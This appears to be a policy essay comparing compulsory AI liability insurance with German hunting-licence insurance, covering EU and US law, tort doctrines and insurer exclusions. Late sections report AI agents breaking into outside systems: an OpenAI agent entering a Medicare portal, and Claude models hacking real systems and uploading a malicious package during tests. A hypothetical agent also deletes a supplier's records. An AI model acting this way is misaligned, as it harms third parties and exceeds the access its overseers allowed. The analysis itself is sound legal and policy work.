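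All of these checks concern the system. A hunting authority checks whether the applicant is reliable, fit and insured, but under the AI Act no authority checks whether a developer could pay a claim. A firm close to bankruptcy can therefore sell a high-risk system if the system meets the requirements.

Article 31 of the Act requires notified bodies to have liability insurance for their assessments of AI systems, unless the state assumes that liability. A body that stops meeting this requirement can lose its authorisation. The Act does not require insurance from the firms that build the systems.

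Germany probably could not fill this gap alone, because the Act harmonises AI rules across the EU and member states generally may not add their own restrictions unless the Act allows them to. An insurance condition for developers would most likely have to come from the EU. Germany has more freedom to set conditions for running a hospital or another business that uses AI.

### Duties that start in 2027 and 2028

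The high-risk rules do not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The rules for the uses listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. The old dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Cooley's overview, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

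Even then, many systems will be exempt. If a developer lawfully sells the first copy of a hiring program in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design after December without meeting the high-risk requirements. A company that buys the program in 2031 gets a system that has never gone through a conformity assessment. The exemption ends if the developer changes the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

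An insurance condition tied to the conformity assessment would miss the exempt systems too. Hunting law avoids this problem because licences expire, so a new condition applies to every active hunter within three years. An AI permit would need an expiry date, or the insurance condition would need its own starting date.

### The insurance duty Parliament wanted

The European Parliament tried to introduce compulsory insurance before the AI Act existed. On 20 October 2020 it asked the Commission to propose a regulation on liability for AI, and attached a draft. The vote was 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to Parliament's summary.

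The draft in the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) made operators of listed high-risk systems strictly liable under Article 4. They could not escape liability by proving that they had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously, but they were not liable for harm caused by force majeure, such as a natural disaster. Article 4(4) required both the frontend operator, such as a hospital, and the backend operator, who keeps the system running and updated, to have enough insurance to cover their liability under the draft. An existing policy was acceptable if it provided enough cover.

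| | Hunting accident with a rifle | Parliament's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Fault, without a cap | Strict, with a cap |
| Death and injury | Insurance of at least €500,000 | Liability and insurance up to €2 million |
| Property damage | Insurance of at least €50,000 | Liability and insurance up to €1 million, including some financial losses |
| Proof of insurance | Before the authority grants the licence | No permit to tie it to |

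Parliament's sums are four times the hunting minimum for injuries and twenty times the minimum for property damage, but they cap the operator's liability. A hunter still owes whatever the insurance does not pay. Under Article 5 of the draft, an operator would have owed nothing beyond the cap, even if one operation of the system hurt several people. If a delivery robot had injured ten people who each lost €800,000, their €8 million in claims would have been reduced to the €2 million cap, and each would have received €200,000. They could still have claimed the rest under other laws, for example from the manufacturer if the robot was defective.

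Insurers would also have faced very late claims, because Article 7 gave injured people 30 years to bring them. Parliament nevertheless hoped premiums would stay low enough not to discourage research, and asked the Commission to work on this with insurers.

Parliament worried that a new system might reach the market before anyone classified it as high-risk, and so operate without compulsory insurance, which a permit condition could prevent. It therefore wanted the Commission to start classifying a system at the same time as the product safety assessment.

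The European Commission did not propose an insurance duty. Its *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) compared three options. The first would make it easier for victims to prove their claims. The second would also add strict liability for certain risky uses of AI, possibly with compulsory insurance. The third would start with easier proof and review strict liability and insurance later. According to the report, most AI systems that would strain existing liability rules were not yet on the market, so no court cases showed how serious the problem was.

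The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of September 2022 would have helped victims prove their claims and deferred the question of compulsory insurance to a review some years after the rules took effect. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year. The proposal contained no duty to insure, but its withdrawal ended the planned review. The new Product Liability Directive does not require developers to insure either.

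### American laws and bills

In 2023, OpenAI supported licences for frontier models. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, American policy has since converged on a weaker duty to write and publish safety frameworks.

Three states have such laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish frameworks, protect whistleblowers, and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will go further and require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). None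 of the three appears to require a developer to obtain permission for a model or to insure against the harm it causes.

New York comes closest to having a permit, because large developers must register. The responsible office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises insurance companies, so it would be a natural place to send insurance certificates and notices of lapse. But the office would need the power to refuse registration before insurance could be a condition of it.

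Revenue thresholds spare small firms paperwork, but the judgment-proof problem is worst among firms with few assets. A federal discussion draft from June 2026 applied only to frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. An insurance condition with the same threshold would exempt a start-up that could never pay for a serious accident, whereas hunting law does not exempt hunters with little money.

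Members of Congress have put forward three major AI proposals, none of which was law on 4 December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act has changed since its sponsors introduced it. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced the bill on 23 July. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that this was seven weeks after the 269-page discussion draft it came from. As introduced, the bill would have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports it. It would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident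 reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place but sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. That approval is the nearest American equivalent to a hunting licence, because the government could refuse it in advance. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Neither proposal appears to require insurance.

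An insurance condition would need elements of both the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. An approval requirement would let the authority withhold approval, and the liability rule would create claims for the insurer to pay. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that similarly paired a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care for AI companies.

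Approving models also takes staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a blueprint for federal oversight, warns that a check before release is only as strong as the agency's ability to keep up with new models. Checking an insurance certificate is much easier than testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities. An understaffed agency could enforce the insurance condition well while approving models it had barely examined, and the public might wrongly take the insurance as evidence that those models were safe.

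### Deployer or developer

In hunting law, the obvious licence holder is the hunter. In AI, whether the deployer or the developer should hold the permit depends on who controls the system, who understands it, who could pay for the harm, and how many firms an authority would have to supervise.

The first argument for having the deployer hold the permit is that it controls the setting in which the system is used. A hospital, for example, decides whether a nurse checks a program's results, and the developer may never learn that the hospital has halved its night staff. The deployer is also the firm visible to the injured person. Parliament cited this visibility as a reason for focusing on operators, whom it compared to car owners.

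The developer has more control over how the system behaves. Parliament recognised that the more autonomous a system is, the more its behaviour depends on whoever writes and updates its algorithms. A developer also receives reports from many customers, so it may recognise a pattern where one hospital would see only a single odd result.

Parliament's draft dealt with divided control by making each operator liable for the whole loss. An operator who paid could then recover from the others in proportion to their control. This works after an accident, because a court can examine what each firm did, but a licensing authority has to know beforehand who needs a permit. Parliament's definition of control would not help the authority much, since it included any action that influences how the system operates, even deciding its input.

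A comparison of assets does not clearly favour either the developer or the buyer as the holder. A frontier developer is usually richer than a clinic, but a start-up that makes one medical program may have less money than the hospital that buys the program.

Developers seem easier to license than deployers because there are fewer of them. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs, and a regulator could quickly read all their insurance certificates. The larger number of deployers is not a strong objection to licensing them, though, since German hunting authorities deal with more than 400,000 licence holders and Germany has fewer than 2,000 hospitals, for example. Developers may also be the hardest group to insure, because five firms are far too few for an insurer to spread the risk among them.

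Authorities lack a list of deployers, and the EU database will provide only part of one. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, deployers must register their use of a listed system only if they are public bodies or act for one. The database may therefore show that a state-run hospital uses a triage program but not that a private clinic does, although the private clinic is more likely to go bankrupt while owing a patient money.

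Requiring both the developer and the operator to hold permits would catch more failures but would create the overlapping policies that Faure and Li wanted to avoid. A reasonable compromise is to license whoever runs the system in the setting where it can hurt people. That is the hospital for a triage program, and the developer for agents it runs on its own servers. If the triage software was defective, the hospital's insurer can try to recover money from its developer.

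### The hunting rule in two cases

The table shows how lawmakers could adapt each part of the hunting rule. Neither permit exists today.

| Part of the rule | Hospital with a triage system | Developer running its own agents |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | Permission to use listed AI systems in patient care | Permission to run agents on a frontier model |
| Holder | The company or public body that runs the hospital | The developer |
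| Authority | The state health authority | The EU's AI Office, or the proposed regulator in the US Commerce Department |
| Certificate | The insurer confirms cover for harm involving the system | The insurer confirms cover for every model the firm runs |
| Notice of lapse | The insurer tells the health authority | The insurer tells the regulator |
| Withdrawal | The hospital stops using the system but stays open | The developer stops new releases first, then its agents |

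#### The hospital

Suppose a private hospital in Bavaria uses a program that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The program gives a man with an unusual heart attack a low priority, and he suffers permanent damage while he waits.

The AI Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. If the triage software is not a medical device, its developer can assess it without outside help. If it is a medical device, the 2026 amendments clarify that the developer must follow the medical device procedure, which may involve a notified body. The EU's 2017 Medical Devices Regulation also requires manufacturers to have enough financial cover for their product liability, in proportion to the device's risk and the firm's size. This requirement sets no minimum sum and does not apply to the hospital.

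The hospital needs no permit to use the program, but as a private hospital it needs a concession, a licence under German trade law, to operate. Lawmakers could make insurance a condition of that concession, but public hospitals do not need one, and a private hospital that lost its concession over one uninsured program would have to close every ward. A separate permission to use high-risk systems in patient care would avoid both problems.

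German health law has a similar condition for doctors. Since 2021, section 95e of Book V of the Social Code has required doctors to prove liability cover when they apply for admission to treat patients under statutory health insurance. The minimum is €3 million per event, six times what a hunter needs for injuries. The admissions committee must suspend a doctor who does not restore missing cover.

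The hospital's certificate would have to state the sum insured and the dates of cover, as a hunter's does, and confirm that the policy expressly covers the triage program. The insurance condition could require a new certificate after a substantial modification, when the AI Act already requires a new conformity assessment. Requiring a new certificate after every software update would be impractical.

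If the law named the health authority as the recipient of lapse notices, injured patients would have the same month of continued cover as people injured by a hunter. But a hunter can hand in a licence in an afternoon without harming anyone else, while a hospital may have reorganised its emergency department around the program and may no longer have enough nurses trained to rank patients without it. Switching the program off overnight could delay treatment for people who were in no danger from the missing insurance.

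A month may also be too short to buy, install and test a replacement. If lawmakers instead treated missing cover as a breach under Article 79 of the AI Act, the hospital could have only 15 working days. Lawmakers could extend the continued cover to six months, for example, and require every hospital with a permit to practise working without the system. The authority could then order a gradual switch back to manual triage while patients remained covered. Insurers would charge for the longer period because they would be covering a customer who had stopped paying.

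Continuity is another reason for the hospital to hold the permit. If the triage program's developer held it and let its insurance lapse, every hospital with the program would have to stop using it at once. With a separate permit for each hospital, a missed premium would affect only one emergency department.

#### The developer

Suppose a developer sells access to agents that run on its own frontier model. A customer asks an agent to find out why a supplier's deliveries are late. The agent breaks into the supplier's computer system and deletes order records there.

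The customer chose the task, but the developer built the model, runs the agents on its own servers and can stop them. The supplier has no contract with the developer and had no reason to expect the agent. The supplier is an injured third party in much the same position as a hiker near a hunt.

In the EU, the developer needs no permission to offer such an agent, and a general office agent normally needs no conformity assessment. But the developer does have a single main supervisor, the European Commission's AI Office. Under the 2026 regulation, the AI Office generally supervises systems that a firm builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions that include regulated products and critical infrastructure.

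The AI Office can inspect the developer, demand access to the system, and order its withdrawal or recall. If the developer ignores an order, the Office can impose penalty payments of up to 5 per cent of average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay. The Office is also responsible for outside assessments before sale, but apart from biometric systems, few of the systems it supervises need one. It could therefore enforce an insurance condition once the agents were running, but the law would have to change before it could refuse permission in advance.

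The MONITOR Act would allow refusal in advance, but approval before release may come too late. A developer can run agents internally for months before selling access to them, and an internal agent with an internet connection can damage other people's computers as easily as a released one. Hunters need a licence to hunt, whether or not they sell the meat. A comparable AI permit would apply as soon as a developer runs agents that can affect outsiders.

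The certificate should then cover the firm and all the models it runs. A separate policy for each version would be out of date within weeks and could leave a gap in cover between an internal test model and the version that customers use. The authority would also need to know whether the policy pays for deleted data and interrupted business, because the supplier in the example lost money even though nobody was hurt.

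Withdrawal is technically easy while the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can cut off its agents within hours. But thousands of businesses may depend on those agents, and the hospital's triage program may too, so the hospital could lose its system even though its own insurance was in order. An authority might hesitate to cause that much disruption over a missing certificate, and a developer that expected this would have less reason to stay insured.

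The authority could first bar the developer from releasing new models or accepting new customers, which would hurt the developer more than its existing customers. It could then end existing services only if cover was still missing some months later. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have allowed something similar through its power to suspend a model's development. The old insurer would have to keep covering injured third parties until the agents stopped.

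None of this works once a developer has published a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Anyone with suitable computers can then run a copy. The AI Act distinguishes between withdrawal, which stops further supply, and recall, which takes a system back or disables it. The developer can remove its download page, but it cannot disable copies on other people's machines.

People who run copies of a published model could need their own permits, at least if they use the copies for business. An authority could find a hospital running a copy, but would have little chance of finding an anonymous user abroad. The developer might still be liable for a defect in the model years later. If it published the weights in 2028, let its insurance lapse in 2029, and a copy caused harm in 2031, a month of continued cover after the lapse would not help the victim.

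For an open-weight model, the authority would have to ask for proof of cover before publication, and the cover would have to last well beyond publication. The developer could buy ten years of insurance in advance or set money aside for later claims. If that cover failed after publication, the authority could still withhold permission for the developer's next model, but the published one would remain in use.

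## Harm that is spread out or hard to trace to one operator

An authority can check that an AI company has a valid policy, but the insurer pays only if someone has a claim against that company. If a patient cannot show whose system injured her, or the law does not compensate the kind of loss she suffered, she gets nothing, however much the policy covers.

In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a Californian paper about frontier models, Weil and Arnold (2025) object to the idea that insurance alone would make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. A company that does not expect to pay damages has no reason to buy cover. Forcing it to buy cover helps little, because an insurer that expects few claims will charge little, however dangerous the system is. They say claims might fail for several reasons, including gaps in the law, new exemptions and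 weak enforcement.

They think victims will generally be able to attribute AI harm to a particular system, whereas nobody can link a particular flood to one company's emissions. That is plausible for an agent whose developer logs everything it does, but less so for a phone call made with a cloned voice.

### Two hunters and one pellet

In hunting, too, it can be hard to prove who caused an injury. In November 1945, Charles Summers was hunting quail in California with Harold Tice and Ernest Simonson. A bird flew up between them, both companions fired in his direction, and a pellet hit him in the eye. The two men were using the same kind of shotgun and the same size of shot. Pellets carry no marks from the barrel, so nobody could tell who had fired the one that injured him.

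In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the Supreme Court of California reversed the burden of proof. Normally, Summers would have had to prove that one particular hunter had probably caused his injury, but the chance was only 50% for each. Because both men had been careless towards him, the court required each to prove that he had not fired the pellet. Neither could, so both were liable for the whole injury. Otherwise the two careless hunters would have paid nothing and Summers would have borne the loss. The court added that defendants are often better placed to know what happened, though this was hardly true of Tice and Simonson.

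Section 830(1), second sentence, of the German Civil Code leads to the same result. If several people were involved and nobody can establish which one caused the harm, each is responsible for it. German courts require that each of them acted wrongfully in a way that could have caused the harm, and that one of them certainly caused it. The rule does not apply if the bullet may have come from another hunter who took proper care.

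A victim can recover more if two careless hunters fired than if only one did. The hiker in the earlier example had €600,000 of losses that her health insurer did not cover, and the hunter's minimum policy left her €100,000 short. If two careless hunters with minimum policies had fired and nobody knew whose bullet hit her, each would owe the full amount, and their two policies together would cover it.

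The rule could work for AI. Suppose agents from two developers break into a supplier's server on the same night, and the order records disappear. If both developers were careless and either agent could have deleted the records, the supplier should be able to claim its whole loss from either developer.

### A developer, a deployer and a user

AI harm more often involves firms and people who each did something different. Suppose a home-care agency uses an AI program to plan its patients' medication. A patient's daughter enters his prescriptions, the program plans a dangerous dose of a blood thinner, and he has a brain haemorrhage that costs him €900,000. The developer may have released a faulty update, the agency may have switched off a dose check, or the daughter may have entered his weight incorrectly.

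If all three were careless and any one of these mistakes could have caused the overdose by itself, section 830 makes each of them liable. But the patient must first prove three careless acts, and with an opaque model he may be unable to prove even one. Summers, by contrast, knew that both men had fired towards him. If the program gave a strange answer although everyone had taken proper care, the patient has no claim based on fault.

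The mistakes may also have combined to cause the harm. Perhaps the update produced the wrong dose, the wrong weight made it worse, and the error went unnoticed because the check was missing. The cause is then clear, but several parties contributed to it. German law makes careless contributors jointly liable, so the patient can claim the full €900,000 from any of them, and they divide the cost among themselves afterwards.

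Joint liability exposes an insurer to the bankruptcy of firms it does not insure. Suppose a court assigns 50 per cent of the responsibility to the developer, 40 per cent to the agency and 10 per cent to the daughter. If the agency is bankrupt and uninsured, the other two must also cover its €360,000, in proportion to their shares. The developer then pays €750,000 instead of €450,000, and the daughter €150,000 instead of €90,000. Requiring the agency to carry insurance would protect the developer and the daughter as well as the patient.

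### Dividing liability by market share

The Supreme Court of California dealt with a much larger group of possible culprits in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell said she had cancer because her mother took DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, while pregnant with her. About 200 companies had made DES, and after so many years Sindell could not find out whose product her mother had taken.

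The court did not extend the *Summers* rule to her case, because she had sued only a few of the companies and the right one might not be among them. Instead, it allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would owe its own share of the damages unless it proved that it could not have made the drug her mother took.

Suppose 1,000 women each lost €100,000 and one company had 30 per cent of the market. Under the rule, it would pay each woman €30,000, or €30 million in total. If every woman could identify the maker and about 300 named this company, it would owe about the same. The rule may make a company pay women it did not harm, but each company's total liability is roughly right because the drug was equally dangerous whoever made it. German courts have not adopted the rule.

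Market-share liability would not help the patient with the haemorrhage, because the developer, the agency and the daughter do not sell competing products. The rule looks more useful for people who lose money to a cloned voice and cannot tell which model produced it. But voice models are not equally dangerous. A developer with 40 per cent of the users might block nearly all fraud, while a small competitor blocks none. Under the *Sindell* rule, the careful developer would still pay 40 per cent of the damages, although its model was used for very little of the fraud. Its insurer would therefore have little reason to offer a discount for better safeguards.

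### Small losses to very many people

Sometimes the cause is obvious but each person's loss is too small to sue over. Suppose a faulty update makes an AI assistant delete files from 200,000 private phones, and restoring them costs €12 per phone. The total is €2.4 million, but hardly anyone will go to court for €12. The developer's insurer would pay very little, and the premium would not reflect the damage.

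German consumer associations have been able to sue for payment on behalf of many people since 2023. BVMed (2026), the German medical technology association, warned its members that these lawsuits and the spread of commercial litigation funding were increasing manufacturers' risk. This risk could make insurance more effective, because an insurer that expects such lawsuits has a reason to ask how its customers test their updates.

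Even a successful collective claim may do little for the people affected. If the developer's policy pays at most €1 million per event and the update counts as one event, the insurer pays at most €5 per phone. Identifying 200,000 owners and sending them the money could cost more than the payout itself. For losses this small, an order to repair the software and a fine are probably more useful than insurance.

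Leaks of personal data can produce larger claims. In a 2024 case about data copied from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that merely losing control of one's data is a harm, and suggested about €100 per person as possible compensation. At that rate, a leak affecting 200,000 patients could cost €20 million.

### Losses that the hunting minimum does not name

The Federal Hunting Act sets minimum cover for personal injury and property damage, the harm that bullets usually cause. AI errors often cause financial loss without any injury or property damage. *Wer haftet, wenn KI einen Fehler macht?* (2026), an announcement of a guide by the German digital industry association Bitkom, gives a wrong forecast and a faulty payment as examples.

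German law generally gives no claim for purely financial loss against a stranger who was merely careless, unless a contract or a special statute provides one. An investor who relies on a stranger's faulty AI forecast therefore usually has to bear the loss. Lawmakers can include such losses in compulsory cover, as they did in motor insurance, but that does not create a claim.

Discrimination is different because the law provides a claim. Under the General Equal Treatment Act, an applicant rejected because of her age can demand compensation, limited to three months' pay if she would not have got the job even without the discrimination. Her claim is against the employer, even if a developer's program caused the discrimination. She also has to suspect that it happened, and a rejection letter will not show how the program ranked her.

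The German insurance industry's model conditions for business liability exclude discrimination claims, though employers can buy separate cover. A law that applied the hunting minimum to hiring software would therefore cover almost none of the harm that software is likely to do.

### What changes on 9 December 2026

The new EU Product Liability Directive, *Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes it easier to claim against developers. The Bundestag scheduled a vote on the German version for 8 October (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026) and passed it that week, according to the governing coalition's press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026) writes in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the new law covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December.

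The government set out the rules in a February 2026 bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*. Parliament may have changed details before the vote, but the directive leaves national lawmakers little room to do so.

#### Software as a product

Under the bill, software is a product whether it runs on a phone or on the developer's servers, so its manufacturer is strictly liable if a defect injures someone. heise's *Update for liability law* explains that it will no longer matter whether a physical part or a line of code caused the damage.

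The bill exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside a business. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects, but the volunteer who wrote it is not. The bill also distinguishes software from information, such as the text of an e-book. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's dangerous medical advice is a defect in the software or just bad information.

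The bill also helps with harm with several contributors. If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the makers of both are liable. In the home-care example, these could be the firm that built the medication program and the developer of the model inside it. Each would owe the patient the full amount, and the daughter's typing error would not reduce their liability if the program was also defective. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can claim from its importer or authorised representative instead, which could matter if the developer is American.

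#### Evidence and presumptions

A claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. DIHK's *Stellungnahme Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), from the German chambers of commerce, objected that these rules contradict basic principles of German civil procedure and would force companies to produce elaborate documentation.

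The government expected disclosure to be a small burden, estimating about 1,000 orders a year and 40 minutes of work for the company in each case. Forty minutes may be realistic for a simple product such as a toaster. A developer asked for the test results, logs and update history of a large model would need far longer, and somebody would then have to explain the material to the court.

The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer does not disclose the evidence, if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems could count as such requirements once they apply. If the claimant establishes a defect and the harm is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm.

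The most important presumption for AI applies when the evidence is available but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its causal role. The claimant then only has to show that whichever is hard to prove is probable. The patient with the haemorrhage might therefore win by showing that the program probably miscalculated the dose, even if no expert can explain why.

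These rules only partly solve the problem of an unknown cause. The patient must still know which program planned his medication, because he cannot demand evidence from a manufacturer he cannot identify.

#### What the new law leaves out

Under this law, only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data. Property used only for work is excluded, as is data with any professional use. The supplier whose order records an agent deleted cannot claim, because it is a company and the records are business data. People who suffered only financial loss or discrimination cannot claim either.

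McDermott's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act* notes that the revised Act applies to products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1989 Act. A program first sold in November 2026 could therefore remain under the old rules for years, unless a later change is substantial enough to make it a new product.

Manufacturers can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, but this is now judged as of the date the product left their control. A developer that can still update its model in 2029 therefore cannot defend itself by showing only that nobody could have discovered the defect in 2027.

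The bill removes the €85 million cap on a manufacturer's total liability for injuries, so insurers no longer know the most a customer could owe. Claims normally expire ten years after the product reaches the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A certificate valid for a year or two covers only a small part of that period.

The law creates these claims without requiring manufacturers to insure against them. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a press release for insurance brokers, warns that businesses' existing policies may leave gaps and urges brokers to check those policies now.

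If the deployer, such as the home-care agency or a hospital, holds the permit, the insured party may also not be the liable one. The new law does not make the agency strictly liable unless it has substantially modified the program. If the software was defective and the agency was careful, the patient's claim would normally be against the developer, and the agency's compulsory policy would pay nothing. This problem does not arise with road accidents because the vehicle's keeper is also strictly liable, so victims can still claim from the keeper's motor insurer (see the bill's explanatory notes).

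### Two American model bills

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, would settle this for frontier models. Another of the institute's proposals, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would make frontier developers strictly liable for disasters even if no defect is proved.

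| | German bill of February 2026 | Model bill on product liability | Model bill on catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may have to pay | Manufacturers, including component makers, and some sellers | Developers, distributors and deployers | Frontier developers only |
| What the victim must prove | A defect that caused the harm, with help from presumptions | A defect that caused the harm | That the model caused the harm |
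| Harm covered | Injury, private property and private data | Whatever the state's product liability law covers | Catastrophic harm only |
| Duty to insure | None | None | Apparently none |

The product liability bill fits the home-care example better. It makes everyone whose conduct was a direct enough cause of the harm jointly liable, and its definition of deployer is wide enough to include the daughter. Developers could no longer use contracts to pass their liability on to customers. They would have to keep test results and logs for at least six years, and if records were missing, the court could assume that they would have counted against the developer. Good logs help trace the harm to whoever caused it, as marks on the pellet would have done in Summers.

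The bill on catastrophic harm applies only if a model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or causes at least $1 billion in property damage. Those totals can come from one event or build up over twelve months, so 100 separate fatal overdoses could count. Each family would still have to show that the model caused the death.

The second bill exempts deployers, so the developer is the obvious party to insure. A developer that publishes a model's weights would also be strictly liable for five years for catastrophic harm it could reasonably have foreseen, even if someone else had adapted the model.

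Neither bill would allow the defence that the model acted on its own. The German bill has much the same effect by making a system's ability to keep learning a factor courts consider in deciding whether the product is defective.

### Who pays when a model acts on its own

President Trump rejected new AI safeguards in September (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*). According to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules.

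Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may not be strong enough. Few courts have ruled on who must pay when an agent acts in a way nobody asked for, or on how careful its developer has to be. The developer trains the model and the deployer gives it instructions, so each can blame the other. An insurer cannot easily price a policy for either without knowing which of them a court will hold liable.

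Some members of Congress want to settle the question by statute. A bill by the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy would make both operators and developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

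Kahn (2026) raises several objections to strict liability in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*. It might not work, it could hold back open-source development, and it might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. For example, a developer that must pay for a care agency's mistakes may prefer to run the care service itself, so that it controls the risk and keeps the profit.

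### The agent in the Medicare portal

Two incidents from 2026 show how these rules might apply to autonomous agents. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. Nobody told the government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

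The developer is known, so nobody needs the rules from *Summers* or *Sindell*. That supports Weil and Arnold's view that victims can usually trace AI harm to a particular system, although here the information came about three months late. Unlike someone hit by a bullet, a person whose data an agent has viewed may never find out, and cannot make a claim until someone tells them.

It is harder to say what anyone could claim for. The body that runs the portal presumably had to pay for an investigation, which is a purely financial loss. If the agent saw patients' records, the patients might be able to sue for serious invasion of privacy, a right Australia introduced in 2025. But the invasion must be intentional or reckless, and a patient would probably have to show that OpenAI's staff were reckless, since an agent has no legal responsibility of its own. Compulsory insurance limited to injury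 and property damage would probably have paid nothing.

### Claude's break-ins during security tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real, and found no attempt at concealment.

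The owners of those systems have a clear defendant in Anthropic, and they may not need strict liability. Connecting a hacking test to the internet by mistake is an ordinary human error, much like firing without checking what is behind the target. CNN (August 2026) and The Indian Express (September 2026) reported that models from Meta and Google had also entered companies' systems during tests, but Anthropic could not easily defend itself by pointing to common industry practice. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that American courts ask what would have been reasonable, not just what was usual. In a 1932 case, a tugboat's owner breached the duty of care by not providing a working radio, although few tugboats had one.

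A claim could still fail because of the type of loss. Many American states restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, so a company that spent $200,000 checking its servers might not recover the money. The federal hacking statute allows some civil claims, but it requires intentional access, and Anthropic's staff believed the models were attacking a simulation. The Hawley–Murphy bill could help if it covers break-ins that nobody at the developer intended.

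The same belief would help a victim who did have a negligence claim. Liability policies usually exclude intentional harm, but the exclusion depends on what the policyholder intended, so an insurer could hardly refuse to pay on the ground that the model had broken in deliberately.

Anyone who installed the malicious package would be in a weaker position than the owners of the systems. A person who installed it might spend a day cleaning an infected computer without learning that the package came from an AI test. Even if they found out, a day's lost work would rarely justify a lawsuit.

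## Whether insurers would sell the cover and make operators safer

A German hunter can choose between several insurers and pay about €66 a year. An AI company that had to prove it was insured would find large insurers preparing to withdraw and a few specialists offering modest amounts of cover. Researchers also disagree about whether insuring the company would make its systems safer.

### Exclusions in ordinary policies

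A typical American business has a general liability policy, which pays if, for example, a customer slips on a wet floor and sues. Many insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk. Since 1 January 2026, insurers have been able to add the office's exclusion for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or computer code, to their policies.

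More than 60 insurance groups have applied to use AI exclusions, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). State regulators had approved over 80 per cent of the requests by April. Some insurers that can now use the exclusions have not yet done so. AIG, for example, secured the option but says it has no current plans to use it. In July, Verisk confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

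Some of the wording is very broad, such as the insurer W.R. Berkley's proposal to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A patient might sue a clinic over a badly given injection and also allege that its AI software mixed up her appointment. The clinic could then lose its cover for the whole claim, even if the software had worked perfectly. A German court would probably reject such a clause in a compulsory policy.

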